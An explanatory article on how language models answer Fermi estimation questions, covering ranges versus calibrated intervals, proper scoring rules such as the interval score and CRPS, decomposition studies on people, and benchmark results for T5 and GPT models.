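# How language models answer estimation questions: vague ranges, shown reasoning and calibrated numbers

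## Estimation questions and what an answer to one can contain

An estimation question asks for a quantity that people have to approximate because counting it or looking it up exactly is impractical, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago or the number of cups of coffee the world drinks in a day. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer with a vague phrase, a single number (a point estimate), a pair of bounds, or half a page of working that ends in a number with a margin around it. To grade these forms against each other, we first need to know what each one contains.

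### The Fermi method

The usual approach is to split the quantity into factors that are easier to estimate, then multiply or divide them. The split is called a decomposition, and a decomposition written out with its input values and arithmetic is a derivation. An estimation question solved this way is called a Fermi problem, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The question of how many piano tuners work in Chicago is traditionally attributed to him. Efthimiou and Llewellyn split it into five easier questions in *Cinema, Fermi Problems, & General Education*: how many people live in Chicago, how many families that makes, what fraction of families have a piano, how many tunings a family needs in a year, and how many tunings one tuner can do in a year.

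Some of the pieces may be Fermi problems themselves. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a test set of such problems for AI systems, gives the example of how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest. The answer depends on the mountain's volume, which also has to be estimated. A solver might treat Everest as a cone or estimate how many Mount Rainiers would fit inside it. Because there is no single correct way to break down such a problem, Kalyan and colleagues consider the reasoning as important as the answer.

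Fermi used these problems to show students how much they could work out by deduction and to prepare them for laboratory work. *The use and potential of Fermi problems in the STEM disciplines* (Bergman Ärlebäck and Albarracín, 2019) reports that the problems were in use in American university physics classes by the middle of the twentieth century, decades before anyone studied what students learned from them. *Fermi problems as a hub for task design in mathematics and STEM* (Bergman Ärlebäck and Albarracín, 2023) lists four ways to get the inputs: an educated guess, an experiment, a search for published data, and a survey. It adds that published data can also contain errors and biases.

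The LessWrong forum entry *Fermi Estimation* sets a modest goal for such estimates, to be within about an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the true value. Errors on this scale are easiest to express as differences in log10. An estimate off by a factor of ten has an error of 1, and one off by a factor of two has an error of about 0.3, whether it is too high or too low.

Fermi's best-known estimate shows what is lost when an answer omits its reasoning. On July 16, 1945, about ten miles from the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, Fermi dropped small pieces of paper as the blast wave passed. They shifted by about two and a half metres, which Fermi took to correspond to ten thousand tons of TNT. The memorandum gives only the observation and the result. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, tried to reconstruct the missing steps. The displacement gives the speed of the air, and the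 speed gives the energy in the blast wave, about 1.5 kilotons. Fermi then needed the fraction of the bomb's energy that was still in the wave at that distance. According to a wartime theory, it was about 0.15, which leads to 10 kilotons. A numerical calculation from the same period would have given a fraction near 0.016, which leads to an impossible 90 kilotons. The choice of this one input changes the answer by a factor of nine, and Katz can only infer which value Fermi used.

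The measured error of an estimate depends on the reference answer, the value a grader compares it against, and here the reference answer is itself an estimate. The established yield is about 21 kilotons. Selby and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, put it at 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. Fermi's error on the log10 scale is 0.32 against the older figure and 0.39 against the newer one. Other measurements vary much more. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, cite analyses of the glassy debris that gave 13 and 40 kilotons, and their own four samples give 9.1 ± 4.5. They do not propose replacing 21 with 9.1. Their method detects fission in the plutonium core but almost none in the surrounding uranium, which explains part of the difference between the two figures.

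### Cups of coffee per day

The coffee question is easier to check. Official statistics count coffee in 60-kilogram bags. The US Department of Agriculture's circular *Coffee* (2026) gives 173.5 million bags (10.4 million tonnes) for 2025/26, the latest completed season, and a forecast of 179.7 million bags for 2026/27. The International Coffee Organization's *Annual Review 2024/25* gives 175.1 million bags (10.5 million tonnes) for 2024/25. A round value of 10.5 million tonnes a year is about 28,800 tonnes a day.

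One common rule for the amount of coffee in a cup, which Coffee Review repeats, is 10 grams for six ounces. The "Golden Cup" standard of 55 grams per litre, which Coffee Chronicler traces to surveys of drinkers' preferences in the 1950s, gives almost the same amount for a 180-millilitre cup. At 10 grams a cup, 28,800 tonnes makes roughly 2.9 billion cups a day.

Because the derivation shows its steps, a reader can find a flaw in it. The official weights are for green beans, while the recipes are for roasted coffee, and by USDA's conversion factor it takes 1.19 kilograms of green beans to make one kilogram of roasted. Correcting for that alone lowers the result to 2.4 billion. Accounting for instant coffee raises it again, because a kilogram of instant takes 2.6 kilograms of green beans but a cup needs very little powder. Countries export roughly 20 million bags' worth of instant coffee each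 year. If that were all the instant coffee anyone drinks, which it surely is not, and a cup took 2 grams, the total would rise to about 2.8 billion. The two omissions nearly cancel, so 2.9 billion will do as a reference answer, although its second digit is unreliable.

Other published estimates vary. Verena Street's *Coffee Consumption Statistics 2026*, a vendor's page, gives 2.25 billion cups a day. ANSA's *Coffee Day* (2024) reports 3.1 billion, a figure from an Italian coffee consortium, and Expert Reviews' *Coffee consumption facts* gives 400 billion a year, or about 1.1 billion a day. None of the three includes a derivation. Dividing the daily tonnage by each figure gives about 13 grams of green beans per cup for 2.25 billion, 9 grams for 3.1 billion, and 26 grams for 1.1 billion. The first two are believable, but the last would require very large cups or much lower world consumption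 than at present. All three figures are still within an order of magnitude of 2.9 billion, so they meet the traditional standard of the Fermi method.

### Six specimen answers

Suppose now that six models answer the coffee question.

| | Answer | Upper bound divided by lower | Stated level | Hedging words | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Hard to say, probably billions" | no bounds | none | yes | none |
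| B | "Between 1 and 3 billion" | 3 | none | no | none |
| C | "2.25 billion" | no bounds | none | no | none |
| D | About 2.9 billion, with a 90% interval of 2 to 4 billion | 2 | 90% | no | yes, with sources |
| E | "2.0 to 2.2 billion" | 1.1 | none | no | yes, with a poor input |
| F | "Between a hundred million and ten billion" | 100 | none | no | none |

Answer D contains the derivation above and adds that a cup might take from 7 to 14 grams, which gives its bounds of 2 and 4 billion. Answer E has the same structure but starts from consumption of 7.7 million tonnes, far below the current figure. It arrives at 2.1 billion, with a small margin on either side.

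A reader might call most of these answers vague, but for different reasons. F might seem vague because its upper bound is a hundred times its lower bound. It still rules out some values, so anyone who believed the world drank fifty million cups a day would learn from it. B has a much narrower range, and D's is narrower still. C is a single number, so it looks like the most exact of the six, but it doesn't indicate how far off it might be.

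B also doesn't indicate how likely the true value is to lie between 1 and 3 billion, and a narrower range would have the same problem. The model might assign that a probability of 99%, or it might leave a fair chance that the value is outside the bounds. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) treats a range of amounts and a probability as two separate ways of expressing uncertainty, which a speaker can combine into a confidence interval. Only D combines them, by giving bounds and a stated level of 90%. For scoring, D is therefore an interval, while B, E and F are ranges because they have bounds but no probability.

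Hedging words, such as "hard to say" and "probably" in A, weaken a claim by an unspecified amount. Readers attach numbers to such words, but not always the same ones. Teigen puts "likely" at around 70%, and cites a study in which people translated "not certain" into probabilities ranging from 5% to 70%. Hedging is also separate from the width of a range. "I think it may be 2.9 billion" is a hedged point estimate, while F is extremely wide and contains no hedge. A grader who searches answers for words like "perhaps" will therefore catch A but miss F.

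Finally, an answer can be vague because it has no derivation, so a reader cannot see where the number came from. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates direct uncertainty, which is about the number, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. Bounds express direct uncertainty, while a derivation with sources lets a reader judge indirect uncertainty. B, C and F include neither a derivation nor sources.

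Answer E has a derivation but is still wrong. Its range excludes 2.9 billion, and its working doesn't justify a margin of 5%, because the amount of coffee in a cup is uncertain by far more than that. But a reader who knows the current consumption can correct E by replacing 7.7 with 10.5 and redoing the division, which gives 2.9 billion. Answer C is closer to the reference answer than anything in E's range, but it has no working to correct, so the same reader can only accept or reject the number.

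### Not knowing the quantity and not knowing the question

Efthimiou and Llewellyn write that Fermi problems "always seem vague", by which they mean that the questions supply almost no information. This vagueness causes some of the spread among answers. van der Bles and colleagues point out that anything people quantify needs a careful definition first, and that in a count of the tigers in India "even a 'tiger' needs unambiguous definition". The word "cup" is even more ambiguous. Bean Poet's *Learn How Much Coffee Per Cup for a Perfect Brew* allows 9 grams of coffee for the five-ounce "cup" marked on a coffee maker, and twice as much for the cups people may actually use at breakfast.

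With the same 28,800 tonnes a day, the small cup gives 3.2 billion and the large one 1.6 billion. If the questioner meant the small cup, D's interval of 2 to 4 billion contains the answer and B's range of 1 to 3 billion does not. The large cup reverses this, even though neither model's information about coffee has changed.

Better data, such as a survey of how much coffee people put in their machines, reduces ignorance of the quantity, but only a definition of "cup" resolves the ambiguity in the question. A model can give that definition in a few words ("counting a cup as 180 millilitres"), and its bounds then need to cover only its ignorance. If it widens the bounds to cover every possible meaning of "cup" without saying so, a reader will mistake the extra width for ignorance of the quantity. The Trinity figures are ambiguous in the same way, since the yield from the plutonium core and the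 total yield answer different questions.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Three further terms describe how good a set of bounds is, and two of them, coverage and calibration, make sense only for many answers taken together. If a model answers a hundred estimation questions, each with a 90% interval, coverage is the share of those intervals that contain the true value (in practice, the reference answer). Calibration is the agreement between coverage and the stated level. If about ninety of the intervals contain the true value, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only sixty do, its intervals are overconfident, meaning that they are too narrow or in the wrong place for the stated level.

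The coffee question alone cannot show whether D's "90%" is well calibrated. The interval contains 2.9 billion, but a badly calibrated model's intervals also contain the right answer much of the time, and a well-calibrated model's 90% intervals should miss it on about one question in ten.

Sharpness is how narrow the bounds are, and it can be measured from a single answer. E is the sharpest of the specimens that have bounds, but its bounds do not contain the true value. F is the least sharp, and a model that answered every question the way F does would have coverage close to 100% while giving its users very little information. Calibration alone does not prevent this, because bounds can contain the true value as often as stated and still be too wide to act on.

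Calibration is not defined for ranges like B, which don't state how likely they are to contain the true value. Anyone with the reference answers can still measure coverage, the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value. But 70% coverage would be exactly right if the model had assigned each range a 70% probability, and too low if it had assigned each one a probability near 100%.

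## The theory of scoring numbers and ranges

An evaluator needs a scoring rule to rank the six specimen answers, meaning a formula that scores an answer against a reference answer. It has to combine how far the answer is from the truth with how much it narrows down the possibilities. A poorly chosen rule can favour ranges too wide to be useful, or single numbers with no margin of error, and a model trained on its scores would learn to give those answers.

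### Why use a log scale?

If a grader measured errors in cups, an answer of 29 billion cups a day, ten times the reference answer of 2.9 billion, would be off by 26 billion. An answer of one cup a day would be off by only 2.9 billion, so it would look nine times better. On the log10 scale, the tenfold overestimate has an error of 1 and the single cup has an error of about 9.5.

Averaging errors over many questions creates a similar problem, because the questions with the largest answers dominate the average. An answer of 1,000 when the truth is 100 is off by only 900, while a 10% error on the coffee question is 290 million cups. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of numerical forecasts, takes logarithms to prevent this.

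On a log scale, the choice of units also doesn't affect the score, as Greenberg (2018) points out in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. If the question asks for cups per year instead of cups per day, the estimate and the reference answer both grow by a factor of 365, and their ratio stays the same. The log scale fails for quantities that can be zero or negative. Greenberg prefers ordinary differences for questions whose answers have similar sizes, such as the year of an event in the twentieth century.

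### Scoring a point estimate

The usual score for a point estimate comes from a school competition. Teams in Science Olympiad answer Fermi questions with a power of ten and nothing else. The rules in Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* (2024) give 5 points for the right power, 3 for a miss by one and 1 for a miss by two. Kalyan and colleagues describe a version of the marking in which each order of magnitude costs a third of the points, and they turn it into a continuous formula:

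score = max(0, 1 − |log10(estimate / reference)| / 3)

An exact answer scores 1, and an answer off by a factor of a thousand or more scores 0. Specimen C, "2.25 billion", is 0.11 below the reference answer in log10, so it scores 1 − 0.11/3 = 0.96. The much less plausible 1.1 billion from Expert Reviews still scores 0.86.

The divisor of 3 is a convention. NJAAPT, an association of physics teachers in New Jersey, describes a contest that deducts one point out of ten for each power of ten of error, under which C would score 0.99. A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Kalyan and colleagues found that answering "1,000" to all their real-world problems earns 0.22 on average.

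The continuous formula does avoid a problem with rounding to whole powers of ten. Science Olympiad rounds a coefficient of 5 or more up to the next power, so 4.9 billion becomes an exponent of 9 and 5.1 billion becomes 10. A 4% difference can therefore lose a competitor two points, but 510 million and 4.9 billion both become 9 even though one is nearly ten times the other.

### Scoring an interval

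C's score would be the same if the model had been certain of 2.25 billion or had picked it almost at random. An interval contains more information, and the interval score uses it. The standard account is by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. They trace the score to papers by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. On log10 values it is:

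interval score = log10(upper / lower) + (2/α) × miss

Here α is 1 minus the stated level, and the miss is the distance in log10 from the true value to the nearest bound, or zero if the interval contains the true value. The formula multiplies the miss by 4 for a 50% interval, 20 for a 90% interval and 200 for a 99% interval. Lower scores are better, which is the convention in most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

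Specimen D's 90% interval, 2 to 4 billion, contains the reference answer of 2.9 billion, so its score is its width, log10(4/2) = 0.30. B (1 to 3 billion) and F (a hundred million to ten billion) also contain the answer and score their widths, 0.48 and 2.0. Neither gives a level, but this doesn't affect their scores, because the level only sets the multiplier on the miss, and their miss is zero. E misses the answer, so its score depends on its level, which it doesn't give.

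Two tests of language models use this score. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) applies it to answers given as powers of ten, and Qin and Andriushchenko apply it to the logarithms of forecasts.

### Why honest bounds score best

A scoring rule is proper if an answerer gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

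To see why the interval score has this property, consider a model choosing the upper bound of a 90% interval. Raising the bound by 0.01 in log10 widens the interval and always adds 0.01 to the score. If the true value lies above the bound, this also reduces the miss by 0.01, which lowers the score by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. Raising the bound therefore lowers the expected score as long as the probability of a value above it is more than 1 in 20. The model should raise the bound until 5% of its probability lies above it. By the same argument, 5% should lie below the lower bound.

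Let X be the log10 of the true value and u the log10 of the upper bound. The derivative of the expected score with respect to u is 1 − (2/α) × P(X > u), which is zero when P(X > u) = α/2. The best bounds are thus the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the model's beliefs. Garrabrant (2018) recommends the rule for calibration games in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, and a reader works through the derivative in a comment under the post. Gneiting and Raftery prove that scores for quantiles stay proper under any increasing transformation of the quantity, so an evaluator can switch from cups to log10 of cups and the score will still be proper.

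Suppose, for example, that a model's beliefs about coffee follow a bell curve in log10, centred on 2.9 billion, with 90% of the probability between 2.05 and 4.1 billion. If the model reports that interval, its expected score is 0.38 (lower is better), of which 0.30 is width and the rest is the expected penalty for misses. Halving the width in log10, to about 2.4 to 3.4 billion, raises the expected score to 0.57, because the true value falls outside the interval about 41% of the time. Doubling the original width, to 1.45 to 5.8 billion, raises it to 0.60, almost all of it width.

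The plain log10 error has the same property for point estimates, since an answerer does best by reporting its median, the value with half of its probability on each side. The Olympiad score can break this rule because it has a floor at zero. If a model gives a 40% probability to a thousand, 20% to a hundred million and 40% to ten trillion, its median is a hundred million. Reporting the median would score 0.2 on average, while reporting either extreme would score 0.4. Beliefs this scattered are probably rare.

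Simpler formulas for intervals can go wrong much more easily. An evaluator might give one point for containing the true value and subtract the width. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the paradox that a rule of this type produces, in which a sensible interval can lose to one that shrinks to a single point when the uncertainty is highest. Widening an interval improves the expected score only if it adds more probability than the points it deducts, and if beliefs are spread thinly enough, it never does. With a deduction of one point per power of ten of width, someone whose beliefs follow a bell curve in log10 should give a single number as soon as the standard deviation exceeds 0.4, a factor of about 2.5, and many estimation questions leave people less certain than that.

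Gneiting and Raftery also tried proper and improper scores on 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. They turned each set of weather forecasts into a bell curve and multiplied its spread by a factor, then looked for the factor with the best average score. The original forecasts were overconfident, with typical errors about 1.55 times their spread. The best factors under four proper scores were between 1.6 and 2.4, which widened the curves. They also tried an improper score, the probability that the forecast gave to values within one millibar of the actual pressure. Its best factor was 0.02, which removed almost all the spread.

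An evaluator also cannot rely on coverage and average width alone. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts per method, Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% intervals, all with coverage close to 95%. One method had a narrower average width than another (3.79 against 4.00) but a worse interval score (10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better), because its intervals shrank to a single point when the outcome was hardest to predict.

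Greenberg, who was designing an app to train people in calibration, lists several practical drawbacks of proper scores. The penalties have no limit, so one terrible answer can ruin an average. An answerer who admits ignorance with a very wide interval loses a lot of points. An interval scores the same whether the true value is at its very edge or in the middle, which Greenberg believes forecasters will find unintuitive. Greenberg's replacement caps the losses. It gives up to 10 points when the true value is near the middle of the interval on a log scale and almost none when it is at the edge.

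Greenberg accepts that the replacement is not proper, and this affects the specimens' scores. If widths are measured in powers of ten and the small widening Greenberg adds to the bounds is left out, D gets 7.6 points, F 2.6 and B 0.8. F and B both contain 2.9 billion, and B is far narrower, but F scores higher because 2.9 billion lies close to B's upper bound. That may be acceptable in a game meant to keep people practising, but it would be a bad way to compare models.

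### Scoring a whole distribution

An interval gives two quantiles of a model's beliefs. A model could also state a complete distribution, with a probability for every range of values, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to answers of this kind. Consider a threshold such as 2 billion cups. The distribution implies some probability that the true value is no higher than 2 billion, and in fact the true value either is or isn't. The squared difference between that probability and 1 or 0 is the error at this threshold. The CRPS adds up these errors over all thresholds:

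CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the stated probability that the value is at most y, x is the true value, and 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. The score is proper, and lower is again better. Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form that is easier to compute from samples. It is the average distance between a random draw from the distribution and the true value, minus half the average distance between two independent draws.

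For a point estimate, the CRPS is the absolute error, so an evaluator can use it to compare single numbers with distributions. On log10 values, C scores 0.11. If C had put a bell curve around the same 2.25 billion, with 90% of the probability between 1.6 and 3.2 billion, it would have scored 0.07. The score would improve because the answer would no longer put all its probability on a wrong value. A curve with the same spread around 2.9 billion would score 0.02.

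*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asks models for distributions over statistics, such as the average funding of a certain group of companies, and grades these distributions with the CRPS. The models chose the type of distribution, sometimes a log-normal, which is a bell curve on a log scale.

### Ranges without a stated level

E's range of 2.0 to 2.2 billion has a width of 0.04 in log10 and misses 2.9 billion by 0.12. As a 90% interval it scores 0.04 + 20 × 0.12 = 2.44, which is worse than F's 2.0. As a 50% interval it scores 0.04 + 4 × 0.12 = 0.52, which is far better than F and almost as good as B. E scores worse than F only when the assumed level is above about 88%.

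| | Interval score at 50% | Interval score at 90% | Interval score at 99% | CRPS, probability spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: 1 to 3 billion | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| E: 2.0 to 2.2 billion | 0.52 | 2.44 | 24.0 | 0.13 |
| F: 0.1 to 10 billion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.27 |

The last column fills the gap another way, by treating each range as a distribution with its probability spread evenly between the bounds on the log scale. E comes first, just ahead of B, even though its distribution gives no probability to the true value. This is because the CRPS depends on how far the probability lies from the true value, and E misses by only a little. Whether E is the best or the worst of the three therefore depends on an assumption that the evaluator has to add.

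An evaluator can always pick a level and compute a score, but the score may then no longer favour honesty. Suppose the model with bell-curve beliefs understands "give a range" as a request for a 50% interval, about 2.5 to 3.3 billion. If the grader applies the 90% formula, the model's expected score is 0.67. With the same knowledge of coffee, an honest 90% interval would have a better expected score, 0.38. The difference comes only from a misunderstanding about the level.

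Each confidence level has its own proper score, and a different range does best under each score. A range given without a level therefore has no unique proper score. An evaluator can solve this by stating the level in the question.

Even a stated level doesn't determine a single interval, since many intervals contain 90% of a distribution, such as the one from the 5th to the 95th percentile and the one from the 1st to the 91st. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that no score can be strictly proper for the instruction "give any interval that contains exactly 90%". It shows the same for the shortest such interval, at least for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice.

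The interval with equal probability in its two tails has a whole family of proper scores. Brehmer and Gneiting show that only the interval score and rescaled versions of it meet two further conditions: they treat misses above and below alike, and they don't change when every value shifts by the same amount. On a log scale, such a shift is a change of units, so evaluators of estimation questions have good reason to want the second condition.

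The evaluator could also fix the width and leave the level open. If the question asks for a range whose upper bound is twice its lower bound, the model should choose the one most likely to contain the true value, and counting hits is a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery argue that intervals can be meaningfully compared only if they have equal coverage or equal width. B, E and F have different widths and no stated levels, so they meet neither condition.

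Comparing scores across levels is risky even when every answer states its level. B would score 0.48 as either a 50% or a 99% interval, although the 99% claim is much stronger and turned out to be right. A reader of Garrabrant's post objected to this. Multiplying the score by α/2 doesn't change which interval is best at a given level, but B would then score 0.12 at 50% and 0.002 at 99%. Both versions of the score are proper, so the theory doesn't determine how much credit a higher level deserves.

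### From a derivation to an interval

A derivation can supply the missing bounds, and often the level too. The estimate is a product or quotient of factors, so its logarithm is a sum or difference of their logarithms. If the errors in the factors are independent, their variances in log10 add.

Suppose an estimate is the product of three factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. A factor of 2 is 0.30 in log10, so the combined uncertainty is √(0.30² + 0.30² + 0.30²) = 0.52, or a factor of about 3.3. Multiplying the three upper bounds would give a factor of 8, which is too pessimistic because it assumes that all three factors are wrong by the full amount in the same direction.

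The "factor of 2" can be a standard deviation or a 90% margin, as long as it is the same measure for all three factors. If the errors follow bell curves in log10, the result is also that measure. For example, three 90% margins of 2 give a 90% interval from the estimate divided by 3.3 to the estimate times 3.3.

The width of D's interval comes almost entirely from one input, the amount of coffee per cup. If a cup takes between 7 and 14 grams, the amount is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 either side of its middle value. If the figure for world consumption has a margin of 5%, and the corrections for roasting and instant coffee have a combined margin of 20%, adding the variances gives about 2.0 to 4.3 billion cups, barely wider than D's 2 to 4 billion. Because the largest uncertainty dominates the total, refining inputs that are already well known does little to narrow the interval.

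Even with its outdated consumption figure, E would have had a range of about 1.5 to 3.0 billion if it had allowed for cups of 7 to 14 grams, as D did. That range contains 2.9 billion and, as a 90% interval, would score 0.30 instead of 2.44.

This assumes independent errors, but errors in a derivation are often related. The variance of a product then gains an extra term for each pair of factors, 2ρσ₁σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two factors in log10 and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For three factors with margins of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the combined margin grows from 3.3 to about 5.5. With a correlation of 1, it reaches 8. A model could make related errors by estimating both the share of people who drink coffee and the number of cups each drinker has from one country where people drink a lot of coffee, which would make both factors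 too high for the world.

Shared errors can also cancel, because dividing by a factor reverses the sign of its error. If a model expresses both world consumption and the contents of a cup in green beans, an error in the conversion from green to roasted coffee affects the numerator and denominator equally and cancels out.

Variances cover only the inputs included in an estimate. D's estimate of 2.9 billion, for example, omits a correction for roasting. If instant coffee did not offset that omission, the estimate would be 19% too high, and the margins on consumption and cup size would not reflect the error.

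## How accurate models are on Fermi problems, and whether decomposition helps

Breaking an estimate into steps lets a reader check the reasoning, but the final number may be no better than a guess. Decomposition replaces one unknown with several, and the errors in the factors combine. Psychologists tested the method on people decades before anyone tried it on language models, and found that it makes some estimates much more accurate and others less accurate.

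### Experiments on people

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), J. Scott Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon randomly assigned 151 people to answer a problem either directly or already split into parts. The split version led to better answers, especially where the subjects knew little. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic found a similar benefit in 1988 with problems such as estimating the value of the cars imported into the United States in a year.

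In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) sorted the problems from both experiments by type. They measured errors as ratios, so an estimate of twice or half the true value has an error of 2. Six of the 1988 problems, such as the amount of mail that post offices handle, had very large answers, and people disagreed widely about them. Direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 99, and decomposition reduced this to 3. Another five problems, such as the number of physicians, had smaller answers, and people roughly agreed about them. Direct estimates for these were off by a factor of 1.8 and decomposed ones by 2.3.

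They then ran an experiment of their own with 280 people and ten problems. These are seven of the results:

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Reference answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
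| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but that figure is the median difference between the two error ratios. If we divide one ratio by the other, the median improvement is a factor of about 3.4.

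Decomposition failed on the question about Argentine immigrants. People were as uncertain about each part as about the whole, and their errors in the parts were not independent, so multiplying the parts made the estimates less accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that for decomposition to help, the quantity should be hard to estimate directly, the parts should be easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts should not all be in the same direction.

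The coffee question meets these conditions if the solver knows the world's coffee consumption, because the amount of coffee in a cup is much easier to judge than a number in the billions. A solver who instead multiplies the number of coffee drinkers by cups per drinker gains much less if they have no idea how many people drink coffee.

In the earlier experiments, the researchers wrote the decompositions. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (1989), Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic trained people to write their own so they could check an estimate they had been given. People could learn to do this well, but wrong facts in the decomposition could seriously bias the result.

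### Models with and without the facts

For the first large test of language models on Fermi problems, Kalyan and colleagues collected 928 real problems, called realFP, from websites, quizzes and olympiads. For each problem, experts wrote down supporting facts and, separately, a small program that computes the answer from them. One problem is how many litres of water a school uses each week. Its facts are that a week has 7 days, a student uses 18 litres a day, and the school has 516 students. The program multiplies these numbers to get 65,016 litres.

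They trained T5, an early language model from Google, to answer either by giving a number directly or by writing a program that a computer then executed. The scores use the scale from 0 to 1 described above, on which each order of magnitude of error lowers the score by a third of a point.

When T5 received the necessary facts, its programs scored 0.36 and its direct answers scored 0.18. The programs had an advantage because the computer did the arithmetic. When T5 received only the question and had to supply the facts itself, its programs scored 0.04 at best and its direct answers scored 0.21, no better than always guessing 1,000, which scores 0.22.

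One of T5's programs had the right structure but gave a badly wrong answer because its inputs were wrong. To estimate how many jelly beans fill a bucket, it divided the volume of the bucket by the volume of a jelly bean. But the volume it used for the bucket was 134 times too small, and the volume it used for the jelly bean was about 4 times too big. Both errors lower the result, so the program returned 10 when the reference answer was about 5,600.

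T5 lacked both good inputs and a reliable way to choose them. Kalyan and colleagues found that without the supplied facts, its decompositions seldom made sense, and the rare good score was probably luck. Supplying the facts also provides much of the structure, since anyone who sees the three facts about the school can guess that they should be multiplied.

Two years later, Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Navigating the Fermi Multiverse*. The table shows their results beside those for T5.

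| Model | Form of answer | Score with facts supplied | Score with question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (2021) | program | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| T5 (2021) | direct | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | program | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | direct | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | direct | 0.66 | 0.22 |

With the facts supplied, direct answers from GPT-3.5 now beat its programs. The main reason seems to be that 30% of the programs failed to run, and a failed program scores zero. The programs that ran averaged about 0.74, close to the score for direct answers. With only the question, 42% failed, and those that ran averaged about 0.40, compared with 0.29 for direct answers to all the questions. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the direct answers, because the model may have written working programs mostly for the easier problems.

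Giving the two GPT models the facts raised their scores far more than changing the form of the answer did. With the facts, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.29 to 0.72 and GPT-4's from 0.22 to 0.66. So by 2023, models could combine good inputs fairly well but had trouble finding them.

### Better prompts and clearer questions

Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, tried to raise the scores with better prompts. They gave 556 of the realFP problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 70B without supplying any facts. The models wrote the prompts themselves, separately for each problem. The simplest prompts had no instructions, the next had structured instructions, and the most detailed also described how the answer would be evaluated.

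The detailed prompts helped a little. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.466 with the simplest prompt to 0.500 with the most detailed, Llama 3's from 0.439 to 0.460, and GPT-3.5's from 0.398 to 0.418. A model would score 0.5 if every answer were off by a factor of about 30.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the wording of the question matters. They had GPT-3.5 sort the problems into "standard" ones, which are clear, neutral and concise, and "specific" ones, which are not. Estimating the share of the sun's energy that reaches the Earth is a standard problem. Estimating how many golf balls it would take to flood all the land on Earth is a specific one, because "the world's oceans" has several definitions.

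With the most detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.500 on the standard problems and 0.353 on the specific ones. The other two models also did better on the standard problems, but it is unclear by how much. GPT-4 Turbo's reported scores of 0.568 on standard problems and 0.499 on specific ones would average 0.53 across all the problems, but its reported overall score is 0.500.

Some of this gap may come from ambiguous wording, like that of "cup" in the coffee question, and not from what a model knows.

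### The median of thirty answers

An easier way to improve an estimate might be to ask the same model many times and combine the answers. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) drew 30 chains of reasoning from each of ten models and took the median of the 30 results. They compared the median with the mean, the most common answer, and the single answer a model gives when random sampling is turned off.

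Their most concrete questions are about how many marbles, sweets or coins fill various small containers. The researchers measured each true value by hand. A one-cup measure, for example, holds 62 marbles. One model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave 30 different answers to that question, from 0 to 73,384, with a median of 81.

Taking the median helped the weaker models most. Error here is the distance from the true value divided by the true value, so an estimate of twice the true value has an error of 1. The median reduced GPT-3.5's average error from 16.8 to 0.64 and Llama 2 70B's from 29.2 to 0.49. GPT-4's error barely changed, from 1.04 to 1.00. The medians of a group of students had an average error of 0.57.

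This measure exaggerates the benefit, because it is not on a log scale and a few enormous overestimates dominate the average. It also makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. GPT-4 would get an error of 1.00 by answering zero to every question, but also by doubling every true value, which would be quite a good Fermi estimate.

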